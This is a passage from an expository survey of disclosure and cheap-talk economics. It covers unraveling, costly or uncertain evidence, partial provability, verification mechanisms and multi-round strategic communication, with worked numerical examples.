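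When a buyer misjudges the quality of a product, the seller gains what the buyer loses, just as the hider in hide-and-seek wins exactly when the seeker loses. Yet the seller discloses everything and the hider stays silent, because the buyer knows which mistake the seller is hoping for, while the seeker doesn't know this about the hider. A known direction of conflict, together with a response that rewards every improvement in the receiver's opinion, therefore drives unraveling, and opposed interests alone neither cause nor prevent it.

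Hagenbach and colleagues apply this to juries and other committees that debate before they vote. Some jurors need much stronger evidence than others to convict, but stronger evidence makes all of them more willing. If each juror can prove what he knows, has evidence independent of the others', and votes for what he believes, full disclosure is an equilibrium under any voting rule. When everyone knows that a juror is keen to convict, the others can assume that anything he leaves vague favours the defendant. If he is known to be keen to acquit, they can assume it points to guilt.

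In *Communication with evidence in the lab*, Hagenbach and Perez (2018) had people play disclosure games with and without loops. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while the others used vague messages. Receivers did better without loops, and senders did better with them.

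## What if silence has an innocent explanation, or proof has a price?

The sceptical buyer assumes the worst about a silent seller because he knows she has proof and could have shown it for free. In practice she may have no proof, or showing it may be expensive. Economists worked out both cases in the 1980s and found that unraveling is only partial, because the best sellers still disclose while the worst keep quiet.

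### When the seller may have nothing to show

Suppose a product's value, v, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Whatever v is, the seller has evidence of its exact value with probability q. Otherwise she has no evidence, and she can't prove that she has none. Ronald Dye introduced this model in 1985, and Jung and Kwon corrected his analysis in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, the model is the most widely used one of incomplete proof.

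Let v* be the price the buyer pays when the seller says nothing. A seller with evidence shows it if v is above v* and hides it if v is below. The buyer therefore faces two kinds of silent seller. A share 1 − q of all sellers have no evidence, and their products are worth ½ on average. A share qv* have evidence but hide it, and their products are worth v*/2 on average. The price for silence must equal the average across both groups:

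v* = [(1 − q) · ½ + qv* · v*/2] / [(1 − q) + qv*]

Multiplying out gives qv*² + 2(1 − q)v* − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

v* = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − q).

| Chance that the seller has evidence (q) | Price for silence (v*) | Share of sellers who stay silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
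| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

In this example, the share of sellers who stay silent is the square root of the share who have no evidence. If one seller in a hundred has no evidence, ten in a hundred stay silent, and nine of those ten are hiding bad news. The buyer knows these proportions but can't tell which of the silent sellers has no evidence.

Unraveling stops because sellers without evidence always stay silent. As more of the others disclose, sellers without evidence make up a larger share of the silent group, and their products are still worth ½ on average, so the price for silence can't fall to zero. But they get less than that average because some silent sellers are hiding bad evidence. When q is 0.75, sellers without evidence get ⅓ instead of ½, and the sellers who hide evidence gain exactly what those without it lose.

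The price for silence is unique in this model, however the values are distributed. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) prove this in *Random Disclosure Costs*, using the fact from Milgrom's shorter proof that the average price must equal the average value. If there were two equilibria with different prices for silence, every seller would get at least as much in the one with the higher price, and the silent sellers would get more. The average price would then differ between the two equilibria, but it must equal the same average value in both.

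Hidden evidence sometimes comes out later. Jung and Kwon describe a case in which investors learn bad news about a company from another source, and its managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. The investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. The bad news lowers the share price if managers stay silent, so evidence that was not worth showing before becomes worth showing. Ben-Porath and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer in which bad market news makes many firms disclose their own bad news at about the same time. They also describe a 2003 model by Hyun Song Shin, in which a manager receives evidence about several projects at random times. The longer he goes without mentioning a project, the more likely it is that he knows it has failed. Proof of success therefore raises the share price more if it comes late.

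### When proof costs something

Now suppose the buyer knows that every seller has evidence, but showing it costs the seller c. This cost might be an auditor's fee, or the harm done when competitors read the same figures. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 introduced models of this kind.

If sellers with values below some cutoff τ stay silent, the price for silence is τ/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff gets τ − c if she discloses and τ/2 if she doesn't, and she must be indifferent:

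τ − c = τ/2, so τ = 2c.

When proof costs c = 0.1, the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent and get 0.1 each. The buyer knows they are all withholding proof and rightly infers that their products are worth little. But a seller whose product is worth 0.15 would keep only 0.05 after paying for proof, so she accepts 0.1. Once c reaches ½, nobody discloses.

Four sellers in five pay the cost in this example, so a seller who has not yet learned her quality expects to spend 0.08 on proof. Her average price is still ½, as it would be if nobody could prove anything, so at that point she would prefer that proof didn't exist, whereas she was indifferent to it when it was free.

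Together, the two obstacles keep more sellers silent than either would alone. If three-quarters of sellers have evidence and showing it costs 0.1, those with evidence hide it whenever their value is below about 0.44. The cutoff would be 0.33 if showing evidence were free, and 0.2 if it still cost 0.1 but every seller had evidence.

### A single model for both cases

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as a disclosure cost that varies at random and that only the seller knows. Their model reduces to Verrecchia's if the cost is the same for every seller, and to Dye's if it is zero for some and infinite for the rest, because a seller facing an infinite cost stays silent, just like one without evidence.

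They also give the exact condition for unraveling. With the lowest possible value set to zero, an equilibrium in which everyone discloses exists if and only if, with probability one, the seller's cost of proof is no higher than the value of her product. The buyer can at worst pay a silent seller nothing, so a seller has no reason to disclose if proof costs more than her product is worth. A fixed cost of 0.1 fails this condition because some products are worth less than 0.1.

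Full disclosure can survive a cost that rises with the product's value. If proof costs 30% of that value, every seller discloses in the only equilibrium, so disclosure costs don't always lead to silence. If proof costs 60%, every seller still discloses when the buyer treats silent products as worthless. But universal silence is also an equilibrium, because the price is then ½ and even the best seller would keep only 0.4 after proving her quality. To choose between such equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues rule out any in which sellers could credibly propose a more favorable interpretation of their silence. By this criterion, full disclosure survives only when there is no equilibrium with some silence.

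In theory, sellers who can't afford proof could signal their product's value by wasting money in public. Suppose proof has a fixed cost of 0.1 and a seller's product is worth 0.05. She could burn 0.05 where the buyer can see it. If he inferred that the product is worth 0.05 and paid that much, she would end up with nothing, the same as if she stayed silent and got a price of zero. A fully revealing equilibrium always exists when sellers have this option. But it is hard to see why these sellers would coordinate on an equilibrium that leaves them all with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues also doubt that they would.

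Random costs also fit the behaviour of firms better. In the two older models, no firm discloses news below a certain cutoff, but managers often publish earnings forecasts worse than analysts expected. Using 19,060 yearly observations of firms, Bertomeu and colleagues estimate an average disclosure cost of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 4.0, both measured in standard deviations of earnings. If costs are normally distributed, as they assume, disclosure is a net benefit to the firm about a third of the time, which would explain why managers publish bad news. The estimate also assumes that costs are unrelated to earnings. If the two are correlated, the same data fit a wide range of average costs.

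### Proving that information is fresh

Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, study forecasters who track something that tends to drift back to its long-run average, such as a borrower's creditworthiness. Each forecaster sees its true value only now and then, and only she knows how long ago she last saw it. She can pay for a certificate that proves the age of her information.

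In their numerical example, current information is worth 1 to a client and loses 36% of its remaining value each period. Information that is one, two, three, four and five periods old is therefore worth 0.64, 0.41, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.11. If a certificate costs 0.1, no forecaster with information more than five periods old buys one. If forecasters get new information with probability ¼ each period, there are two equilibria with certificates. Forecasters certify information up to three periods old in one and up to four periods old in the other, so the share who buy certificates is 68% or 76%.

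When information can be arbitrarily old, any positive cost rules out full disclosure. The value of very old information is so close to its minimum that proving its age gains less than the certificate costs, just as it isn't worth paying the fixed cost of 0.1 to certify a product worth less than 0.1. This depends on the state's drift back to its average. If the state wandered without that drift, proving that information was two periods fresher would be worth the same however old it was.

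The same drift has a less obvious effect, which Shrestha and colleagues call stale consensus. Forecasters with very old information all predict something close to the long-run average, so they agree with each other while knowing almost nothing about the present. They also have little reason to certify anything. A client would be wrong to take their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues note that this could happen in software that coordinates several AI agents, and they suggest recording when each agent last observed its source.

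### Taking risks because failures can stay hidden

So far the seller has taken her product's value as given. If she can choose that value, the option to hide bad results affects her choice. In *Disclosure and Choice* (2014; journal version 2018), Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman consider a manager who cares only about today's share price. She secretly picks one of two projects. The safe one makes the firm worth 4 for certain, and the risky one makes it worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. With probability q, she then gets evidence of the result, which she can show or hide.

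Suppose investors expect the safe project. They pay 4 when she is silent, because they assume she has no evidence. If she secretly takes the risky project, she can show a 6 and hide a 0, so her expected price is 4 + q. So investors can't expect the safe project in equilibrium. When q is ½ or less, she always takes the risky project, and the firm is worth 3 on average. Investors anticipate this, so she ends up worse off than if she could have promised never to disclose anything.

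When q is ¼, the manager would lose by switching to the safe project. Investors who expect the risky project pay about 2.57 for silence, and she could prove the safe project's value only a quarter of the time. Her expected price would be about 2.93, less than the 3 she expects from the risky project. When q is above ½, she takes the safe project with probability 2q − 1. The problem disappears only as q approaches 1, when she can almost always prove the project's value and silence therefore signals bad news.

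The loss can be larger than a quarter. Suppose the manager can choose between a sure 1.8 and a one in ten chance of 10, which is worth 1 on average, and she gets evidence one time in ten. She can choose the gamble in equilibrium. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that if no project can end below zero and the manager has some chance of getting evidence, the average value is never less than half of the best available, though it can come arbitrarily close to half. If a quarter of her payoff depends on the firm's true value, the average value is at least three quarters of the best available.

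The bias reverses if an opponent holds the evidence. A politician whose challenger can publicize failures but has no reason to publicize successes will choose policies that are too cautious. Here nothing limits the loss if the politician cares only about what voters believe. When both sides are equally likely to have evidence, the two biases cancel out and the politician chooses the best policy. It may therefore be better to give a critic and the person in charge equal access to evidence than to give either of them more.

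### Choosing what to know

Sellers can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who starts out knowing no more than the receiver and secretly chooses what to learn. He shows that if she can prove some news good enough to help her even when the receiver is as sceptical as possible, then in every equilibrium she reveals everything she has learned. She influences the receiver by choosing which facts not to learn.

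For example, suppose a device has a 30% chance of working, and a buyer wants it only if that chance is at least 50%. The seller can design any test and can prove exactly how likely the device is to work, given the result. If she used a test that revealed whether the device works, she would make a sale 30% of the time. Instead, she can use a test that every working device passes and that three in seven faulty devices also pass. Then 60% of devices pass, and the buyer accepts any that do because half of them work. The seller has hidden nothing, because she doesn't know which of the devices that passed are faulty.

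The buyer would do better if the seller could prove less. Suppose the seller can certify only that a device definitely works, and cannot prove any weaker claim. The lenient test is then useless to her, so she finds out whether each device works and sells only those that do. Escudé shows that rules of this kind are best for the receiver when there are two possible states.

When finding evidence takes effort, a conflict of views can be useful. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 2009 model by Che and Kartik in which a decision-maker chooses an adviser. An adviser who already agrees with her has little to gain from changing her mind, so he does little research. One who disagrees expects the evidence to persuade her, so he works harder to find it. He also hides more of what he finds, but she may still prefer him.

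### What would restore disclosure?

In Dye's model, one could try to make it common knowledge who has evidence, for example with a public register of everyone who has taken a test. If sellers without evidence could prove that they have none, they would do so and get ½. The buyer would then know that every silent seller was hiding something, and unraveling would resume. An incomplete register helps less than one might hope, because the share of sellers who stay silent is the square root of the share who have no evidence. Cutting the share without evidence from 25% to 1% cuts the silent share only from 50% to 10%. A register also doesn't help when showing the evidence costs too much, or when the seller has deliberately avoided taking the test.

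In Verrecchia's model, lowering the fixed cost of proof shrinks the silent group, but some sellers stay silent as long as proof costs anything. Lowering the cost can also raise total spending on proof, because more sellers disclose. At a cost of 0.4, a fifth of sellers disclose, and average spending across all sellers is 0.08. At a cost of 0.25, half of them disclose, and average spending rises to 0.125. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, find that when the sender must first acquire the evidence, the receiver may prefer certification to have a positive cost.

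A law could instead require sellers to disclose whatever they know. If it covered everyone with evidence, only sellers without evidence would stay silent, and the buyer would pay them ½. If it covered only half of those with evidence, a silent seller would be more likely than before to have none, so the sellers not covered would hide evidence more often. With q at 0.75, the cutoff below which they hide it would rise from 0.33 to about 0.39, though fewer sellers in total would be hiding evidence.

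Such a law can also discourage people from learning anything. Suppose no seller knows her product's value, and a secret test that reveals it costs 0.05. Without the law, a seller who tests can show good results and hide bad ones. Even if buyers paid ½ when a seller stayed silent, this option would raise her expected price to 5/8, which more than covers the test. All sellers therefore test, buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality, and sellers end up disclosing every result. With the law, buyers know that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay her ½. Testing also earns ½ on average, so nobody pays 0.05 for it, and the buyer learns nothing. To avoid this, the law would have to require the test as well, and every seller would have to pay for it.

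In this example, sellers prefer the law because it saves them the cost of testing. Ben-Porath and colleagues report a similar result by Chade and Pram for college entrance exams. Students who skip the exam because they doubt their ability are better off if everyone who takes it must reveal the score. Without that rule, universities can't distinguish them from students who took it and did badly.

Dye found that stronger penalties for withholding can also backfire by reducing disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden bad news may pay more for a silent seller's asset, which makes silence more attractive. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) finds that penalties can work better when firms receive news at random times between compulsory reports. If the legal rules are neither too strict nor too lax, firms switch from disclosing sparingly to disclosing candidly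 before the next report is due.

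## What if only part of the truth can be proved?

So far, we have assumed that anyone with evidence can show all of it. Often they can't, because an interview lasts an hour, a label holds a few lines, and a judge can hear only so many witnesses. The seller must then choose which fact to prove, and the buyer must work out why she chose it.

### When one proof is not enough

Suppose the pianist from the earlier example might play classical, blues, both, or neither. If there is time for only one piece, a pianist who plays both can prove that she plays either kind, but she can't prove that she plays both, because someone who plays only the kind she chose could have played the same piece.

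Evidence is called normal when this problem doesn't arise. Formally, each type t must have some message m* in M(t) such that

m* ∈ M(t′) if and only if M(t) ⊆ M(t′).

Sending m* then proves as much as sending every message that t has. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) introduced an equivalent condition called full reports. The name "normality" comes from a 2007 paper by Bull and Watson. The pianist's evidence would be normal if there were time for two pieces.

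Normality only means that limits on time and attention don't force anyone to leave evidence out, so normal evidence can still prove little. In Dye's model, a seller without evidence satisfies the condition by staying silent, because she has nothing to leave out.

### One good feature out of three

In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied a seller who cannot disclose everything. In the version Ben-Porath and colleagues describe, a product has N features, each good or bad, and its value is the number of good ones. The seller knows all the features but has time to prove only one.

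Suppose a product has three features, each equally likely to be good or bad. If all three are good, the product is worth 3, but the seller can't prove it, so unraveling never starts.

In one equilibrium, she picks one of the good features at random and proves that it is good. The buyer learns only that at least one feature is good, and he pays 12/7, or about 1.71. If she can't prove that any feature is good, he pays nothing.

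In another equilibrium, both sides expect her to prove the first good feature in an order they both know, such as the order on the box. If she proves the first feature, the buyer pays 2, because each of the other two is still equally likely to be good or bad. If she proves the second, he concludes that the first is bad and pays 1.5. If she proves the third, he pays 1. Proving an earlier feature always earns her more, so she follows the convention out of self-interest, and the buyer learns from her choice about features she hasn't mentioned.

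| What the seller proves | Buyer's average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Feature 1, good or bad | 0.50 |
| Any good feature, picked at random | 0.43 |
| A good feature picked at random from features 1 and 2 only | 0.42 |
| The first good feature on the list | 0.31 |

Fishman and Hagerty asked how much choice the law should leave the seller, and found that in some cases, rules that limit her choice make disclosure more informative. In the fourth row, for example, a good feature means slightly more because she had only two to pick from. But a rule that left her no choice, as in the second row, would leave the buyer worse informed than no rule.

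The buyer in this model pays what he thinks the product is worth, and nobody punishes the seller. But he needs to know that she wants a high price, and for the best result he also needs to know the list. If he thought she was picking at random, he would pay 1.71 for a product whose only good feature was the third.

### A claim and a coin toss

The buyer can also ask the seller to make a claim first and then decide which part of it to check. In the example with documents A and B, the receiver did this using a coin toss and a fine. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if evidence is normal, the receiver can do just as well without the coin toss by asking everyone to state her type and show all her evidence at once.

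The coin toss achieves much less without the fine, because someone with one document could claim both, win half the time and never lose anything. The listener in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) faces this problem. He can check one of two facts before he accepts or rejects a request, and rejection is his only way to punish a lie.

For example, an employer wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his previous jobs, but she has time to call only one former employer. The worker says he did well in both. If she rejects him, she may lose someone who did. If she calls the first employer, she will hire a worker who did well only there, and the same goes for the second. If she hires him without calling anyone, both of these unsuitable workers can get in. So however she randomizes, her chances of a mistake with these three types, written μ, must satisfy

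μ(good, good) + μ(good, bad) + μ(bad, good) ≥ 1.

Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle because the three types form an L on a grid. If all four combinations of good and bad are equally common, the employer is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Tossing a coin to decide whom to call achieves this minimum, but so does rejecting everyone.

In other cases the coin helps a great deal. Suppose two witnesses each name one of ten possible hours, all combinations are equally likely, and a judge wants to release the suspect only if the two hours differ. He has time to investigate only one witness, and he can't tell from one witness's answer whether the other agreed. But he can ask the suspect's lawyer to state both hours, toss a coin to choose which witness to investigate, and release the suspect if the stated hours differ and the one he checks is correct. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer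 has to lie about one of them, and the judge catches the lie half the time. He makes a mistake in 5% of cases, compared with 10% if he always releases the suspect and 9% under the best rule without a coin.

If the lawyer instead had to persuade the judge that the witnesses agree, the coin would work very badly. She would have a reason to lie in 90% of cases, and half of those lies would succeed. The judge would do best to refuse every request, and would then be wrong in 10% of cases.

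Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with two facts, the best rule needs no randomization beyond a fair coin, and that it leads to a mistake at most a third of the time. Often it doesn't need the coin. Suppose an applicant has two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and deserves to be accepted if they add up to at least 1. A random check of his claims is wrong a quarter of the time. Accepting him only if he can show one score of at least 2/3 is wrong a sixth of the time, and no rule does better.

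The listener doesn't have to commit to these rules in advance, because some speakers do lie and so he wants to check. The dean with the job slot had to commit because his checks cost money and never caught anyone. If lawyers whose witnesses agree tell each possible lie equally often, a judge who hears a claim thinks it 90% likely to be true and is equally suspicious of both halves, so he is content to toss a coin to decide which half to check. The judge must know that the lawyer wants the suspect released whatever the facts are. Experimenters have since had people play games based on this model.

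### When one test reveals everything

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, ask when a receiver who can check only one of several facts can learn them all. In their example, a firm wants to know a programmer's skill in maths and in coding but can test only one. The programmer wants the firm to think the sum of the two skills is as high as possible.

Suppose a job candidate's maths is worth 6 and his coding 2. If the firm lets him choose the test, he picks maths, and the firm learns that his maths is 6 and that his coding is no better. The firm can learn both skills by asking him what share of his total skill is maths and using that share as the probability of testing his maths. He says 75%. Three times out of four, the firm tests his maths, finds 6, and works out that his coding must be 2. Otherwise it tests his coding, finds 2, and works out that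 his maths must be 6.

If he lied and said 50%, the firm would test each skill half the time. After the maths test it would think he had 6 in both skills, for a total of 12. After the coding test it would think he had 2 in both, for a total of 4. The average is 8, which is his true total. Every other lie also averages 8. If he reports a maths share p when his skills are x and y, the firm's average estimate is

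p · (x/p) + (1 − p) · y/(1 − p) = x + y.

A programmer who cares only about the average therefore does equally well by lying or telling the truth. If he dislikes risk, he strictly prefers the truth, which gives him 8 for certain.

This works because his payoff is the sum of the two skills. In general, let V(x, y) be his payoff when the firm believes that his skills are x and y, and set V(0, 0) to zero. Suppose the firm gives nothing to anyone it catches lying. Someone with skills (x, 0) who claims (x, y) succeeds whenever the firm tests maths. If it does so with probability p, then deterring him requires pV(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0). Deterring someone with skills (0, y) requires (1 − p)V(x, y) ≤ V(0, y). Adding the two conditions gives

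V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

Carroll and Egorov show that when this holds for all skill levels, the firm can learn everything. So one test is enough if the two skills are substitutes, but not if they are strong complements. If pay depends on the weaker of the two skills, someone who is good at maths and hopeless at coding has nothing to lose by claiming both. The firm would have to test coding every time to stop him, but also maths every time to stop someone with the opposite skills. The employer with time for one call has the same problem, because she wants only workers who did well in both jobs.

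With more than two skills, one test is enough whenever each skill adds less to the payoff as the others increase, a property called submodularity. One test isn't enough if some combination of skills is worth more than the sum of what each is worth alone.

In the proof of the general condition, the firm harshly punishes anyone it catches lying by treating him as having no skill, even when the test has just shown that he has some. Carroll and Egorov suggest that the firm might refuse on principle to hire liars. If the firm must accept what its test shows, one test is still enough under submodularity, but not for every payoff that meets the general condition. The programmer's mechanism needs no punishment, because if skill has no upper limit, every test result is consistent with whatever share he reported. It doesn't need commitment either, since the firm expects to learn the same thing from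 either test.

The firm needs to know how the programmer's payoff depends on its opinion of him, which is more than the sceptical buyer had to know about the seller. But it doesn't need to know how common each level of skill is, whereas the buyer choosing between three features needed that kind of information to set a price.

All of these checks involve a single receiver. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) considers a mass audience whose members each decide whether to pay for a check. In that model, cheaper checking makes the sender's best public message less informative, the opposite of its effect in models with one receiver. This result concerns only the public message, so people who check may still end up knowing more.

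### A rival who can only refute

A rival who gains from exposing lies can replace most of this machinery. In an example that Ben-Porath and colleagues base on Lipman and Seppi's paper, a judge must decide how much damage one lawyer's client did to the other's. Both lawyers know the true figure. Lawyer 1 wants the judge to set a high figure, and lawyer 2 wants a low one. Lawyer 1 has no evidence. For each false figure, lawyer 2 has a document that proves only that this figure is wrong, and she can show only one document. If the true damage is $40,000, she can prove that it isn't $60,000, but this doesn't rule out any other figure.

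Lawyer 1 names a figure first. Lawyer 2 then shows a document and names a figure of her own. The judge accepts lawyer 1's figure unless lawyer 2 has refuted it, in which case he accepts hers.

If lawyer 1 says $60,000, lawyer 2 will refute it and name a figure well below $40,000. If he says $30,000, she will refute that too and name an even lower one. His best choice is $40,000, which she can't refute, so the judge learns the truth from the lawyer who has no evidence. Lawyer 2 would name the lowest figure she could, so her figure would punish lawyer 1 but give the judge no information.

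The judge only needs to know that the two lawyers want opposite things, not which one wants a high figure or even what range of figures is possible. The seeker in hide-and-seek failed because he didn't know which mistake the hider was hoping for, and a rival makes up for that ignorance. Lipman and Seppi conclude that surprisingly little proof is needed when the decision-maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, their earlier working paper, suggests applications that include political debates, lobbying and fights for control of a company.

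However, Lipman points out that the scheme fails if the lawyers speak at the same time, since lawyer 2 must hear the false figure to know which document to show. It would also fail if the lawyers had secretly agreed to split the award, because lawyer 2 would then let an inflated figure stand.

Milgrom and Roberts assumed much better evidence but a much less capable judge. Their lawyers can prove any true fact, but the judge may not be sophisticated enough to draw conclusions from silence. Suppose he believes whatever the lawyers have shown him. If his estimate is too high, lawyer 2 proves the true figure, and if it is too low, lawyer 1 does. The judge doesn't have to be suspicious, punish anyone or know what either lawyer wants. But this works only if, for every mistake he might make, at least one lawyer prefers the truth. Two sellers of equally unsafe products would have no such reason to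 correct a buyer who thought both were safe.

Partners, unlike rivals, can reduce disclosure. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two partners' results can only be revealed together. If either partner can decide to publish both results, unraveling happens as usual. If both must agree, a partner with a bad result can block the other's good one, and outsiders can't tell who objected. Suppose each result is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, each partner agrees to publish only if her own result is above about 0.38, so they publish nothing 62% of the time.

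### When should the receiver tie his own hands?

The sceptical buyer pays little for silence because he thinks silent sellers have poor products. A receiver could also promise in advance to treat silence harshly, whatever he believes about the silent sender. Ben-Porath and colleagues use an example with 1,000 types to show when this promise is useful.

The sender's type is a number from 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 is twice as common as any other and can't prove anything, while every other type can prove its number. The sender wants the receiver to choose as high a number as possible. Suppose first that the receiver gets 1 for choosing the sender's exact number and 0 otherwise. When he sees no evidence, his best guess is 1,000, because that type is the most common and is always silent. Every type therefore stays silent, and he is right with probability 2/1,001. If he could commit to choosing 0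 after silence, every type with evidence would show it, and he would be right with probability 999/1,001.

He would badly want to break this promise. Once all the others had disclosed, a silent sender could only be type 1,000, so he would be choosing 0 while knowing the right answer. If senders expected him to break it, they would all stay silent again.

Suppose instead that his loss is the square of his error, as it was for the furnace buyer. The promise to choose 0 is then needlessly harsh. Raising the response to silence to 1 reduces his error with type 1,000 and doesn't discourage anyone from disclosing. Raising it to 2 would lose him type 1's disclosure but still leave him better off. He keeps gaining until the response reaches about 61.8, which is the average of type 1,000 and types 1 to 61, with type 1,000 counted twice. He would choose the same response without any commitment, as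 in Dye's model, so he gains nothing by making a promise.

*Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) summarizes a general version of this result, which Hart, Kremer and Perry proved in 2017. They assume that the receiver chooses from a continuous range, that for any belief his expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as his choice increases, and that the sender always wants a higher choice. They study truth-leaning equilibria, in which a sender who is indifferent tells the whole truth and the receiver takes any unexpected disclosure at face value. Under their assumptions, such an equilibrium always exists, and the receiver does as well in it as he would by committing in advance to the best possible way of responding to disclosures. Their theorem doesn't cover the game of guessing an exact number, because all wrong guesses are worth the same to the receiver,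 however close they are.

Jiang shows that truth-leaning equilibria may not exist when the receiver has only a few options. His example is an aircraft regulator who can approve or reject a design. Good and bad designs are equally common, and the manufacturer has proof of the fault in two-thirds of the bad ones. The regulator approves only if a design is at least two-thirds likely to be good. If manufacturers disclosed every known fault, a design with no disclosed fault would have a 75% chance of being good, and the regulator would approve it. But then manufacturers would hide the faults, which would lower the chance to 50%. In equilibrium, the regulator rejects every design and manufacturers hide known faults at least a quarter of the time. They gain nothing by hiding faults when rejection is certain, but if they disclosed them all, the regulator would approve designs with no disclosed fault.

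Commitment wouldn't help this regulator. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that commitment doesn't help a receiver who has only two options when no type of sender is indifferent between them. Their result also covers Glazer and Rubinstein's listener.

The dean needed commitment only because he had to pay for his checks. Suppose instead that the departments hold the evidence, and each either can prove how much good the slot would do there or has no evidence. For each department, the dean can work out how much good to expect from the slot if the department proves nothing, as the buyer does in Dye's model. He favours the department for which this expected value is highest. It gets the slot unless another department proves a value higher than that, in which case the slot goes to whichever department has proved the highest value. No other rule serves the dean better on average, and he doesn't have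 to promise to follow it, because it always picks the department that he expects to use the slot best.

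## Does more talk help when nothing can be checked?

The furnace seller's talk is hard to believe because he wants the same thing whatever the facts are. When what the sender wants depends partly on the truth, the receiver can believe some of what she says, and a richer language or a longer conversation might let her convey more. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this case in 1982.

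### A manager who wants slightly too much

Suppose a manager knows what share of a fund her project needs. This share, t, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The fund's owner chooses a, the share he gives her. He wants a to equal t, but she wants it to equal t + b, where b is her bias. Each loses the square of the distance between a and the share they want.

The manager can't credibly state the exact share. If the owner believed her, she would add b to the true figure. But she can credibly name a range, as long as a manager on the border between two ranges is indifferent between them. Suppose the border is at t, the range below it has length L and the range above it has length L′. The owner gives the midpoint of whichever range she names, so she gets t − L/2 or t + L′/2. She is indifferent if her ideal, t + b, lies halfway between these two amounts:

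t + b = t + (L′ − L)/4, so L′ = L + 4b.

Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, they fill the space from 0 to 1 when NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since L must be positive,

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, there are at most three ranges, with borders near 0.13 and 0.47. The owner gives 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on the range. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one range is left, so the owner learns nothing. Even a bias of 0.001 allows only 22 ranges.

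A larger vocabulary doesn't change this. Even with a million words, the manager with a bias of 0.05 could convey only "low", "medium" or "high". She doesn't benefit from being vague either. Forges (2019) notes in *Games with incomplete information*, a survey of this literature, that both players do better on average when the ranges are finer.

### Adding a second round

In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) let the two sides meet face to face before the expert writes a report. The meeting can help even at a bias of 0.25, where a single message is useless.

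In one equilibrium, a manager who needs between 0.08 and 0.97 says "middling", and the owner gives her 0.52. Otherwise she says "extreme", and the two hold a lottery that ends the conversation with probability 0.56. If it ends, the owner gives 0.31. If it continues, she says whether her need is low or high, and he gives 0.04 or 0.98. His average squared error falls by about a sixth, from 0.083 to 0.070.

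A manager who needs 0.08 would like 0.33. If "extreme" always led to a second question, she would end up with 0.04 and would rather say "middling". The lottery gives her a good chance of getting 0.31, almost what she wants, which makes her just willing to say "extreme". So the gain comes from uncertainty about whether the conversation will continue.

In a jointly controlled lottery, neither side can rig the odds. For even odds, both call heads or tails at the same moment and stop if the calls match. If one of them calls at random, the other can't change the odds. Forges traces this device to work by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns in 1968.

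Krishna and Morgan's second round makes informative talk possible at biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.35, instead of only below 0.25. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues find in *Straight Talk* (2017) that at biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, each further round allows a slightly better equilibrium, however many rounds there have already been. They study only conversations in which, at each stage, one of the two possible messages ends the talk, so other kinds might do better. At biases of 1/8 or less, Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is already as good as using a trustworthy mediator who hears the manager's report and decides what to pass on. At biases of ½ or more, even a mediator can't help.

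*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) characterizes what conversation can achieve in two-person games where one side is better informed, and shows that long conversations can achieve more than a single message.

But extra rounds don't help the furnace seller. His last message can't change the price, just as a single message couldn't. That makes the message before it effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier message. Forges reports a related result by Lipnowski and Ravid. If the sender's preferences don't depend on the facts, extra rounds never raise the best average payoff she can get from talk, though they can sometimes help the receiver.

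### Acting between messages

Talk can achieve much more if the receiver also acts after each message. *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013) shows that an expert can then reveal everything within a finite number of periods.

The method starts by grouping types that are far apart. Suppose a manager's bias is 0.05 and the owner knows the manager needs either 0.2 or 0.7. She will tell him which, because a manager who needs 0.2 wants 0.25, and 0.7 would be far too much. If the two possibilities were 0.2 and 0.25, she would claim 0.25 either way.

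The hard part is getting each type of expert to join the right group, and the receiver's early actions provide the incentive. Golosov and colleagues also explain that he takes those actions because the expert will keep giving him information only if he does. Both sides therefore have something to lose in each period, which they would not have if they only talked.

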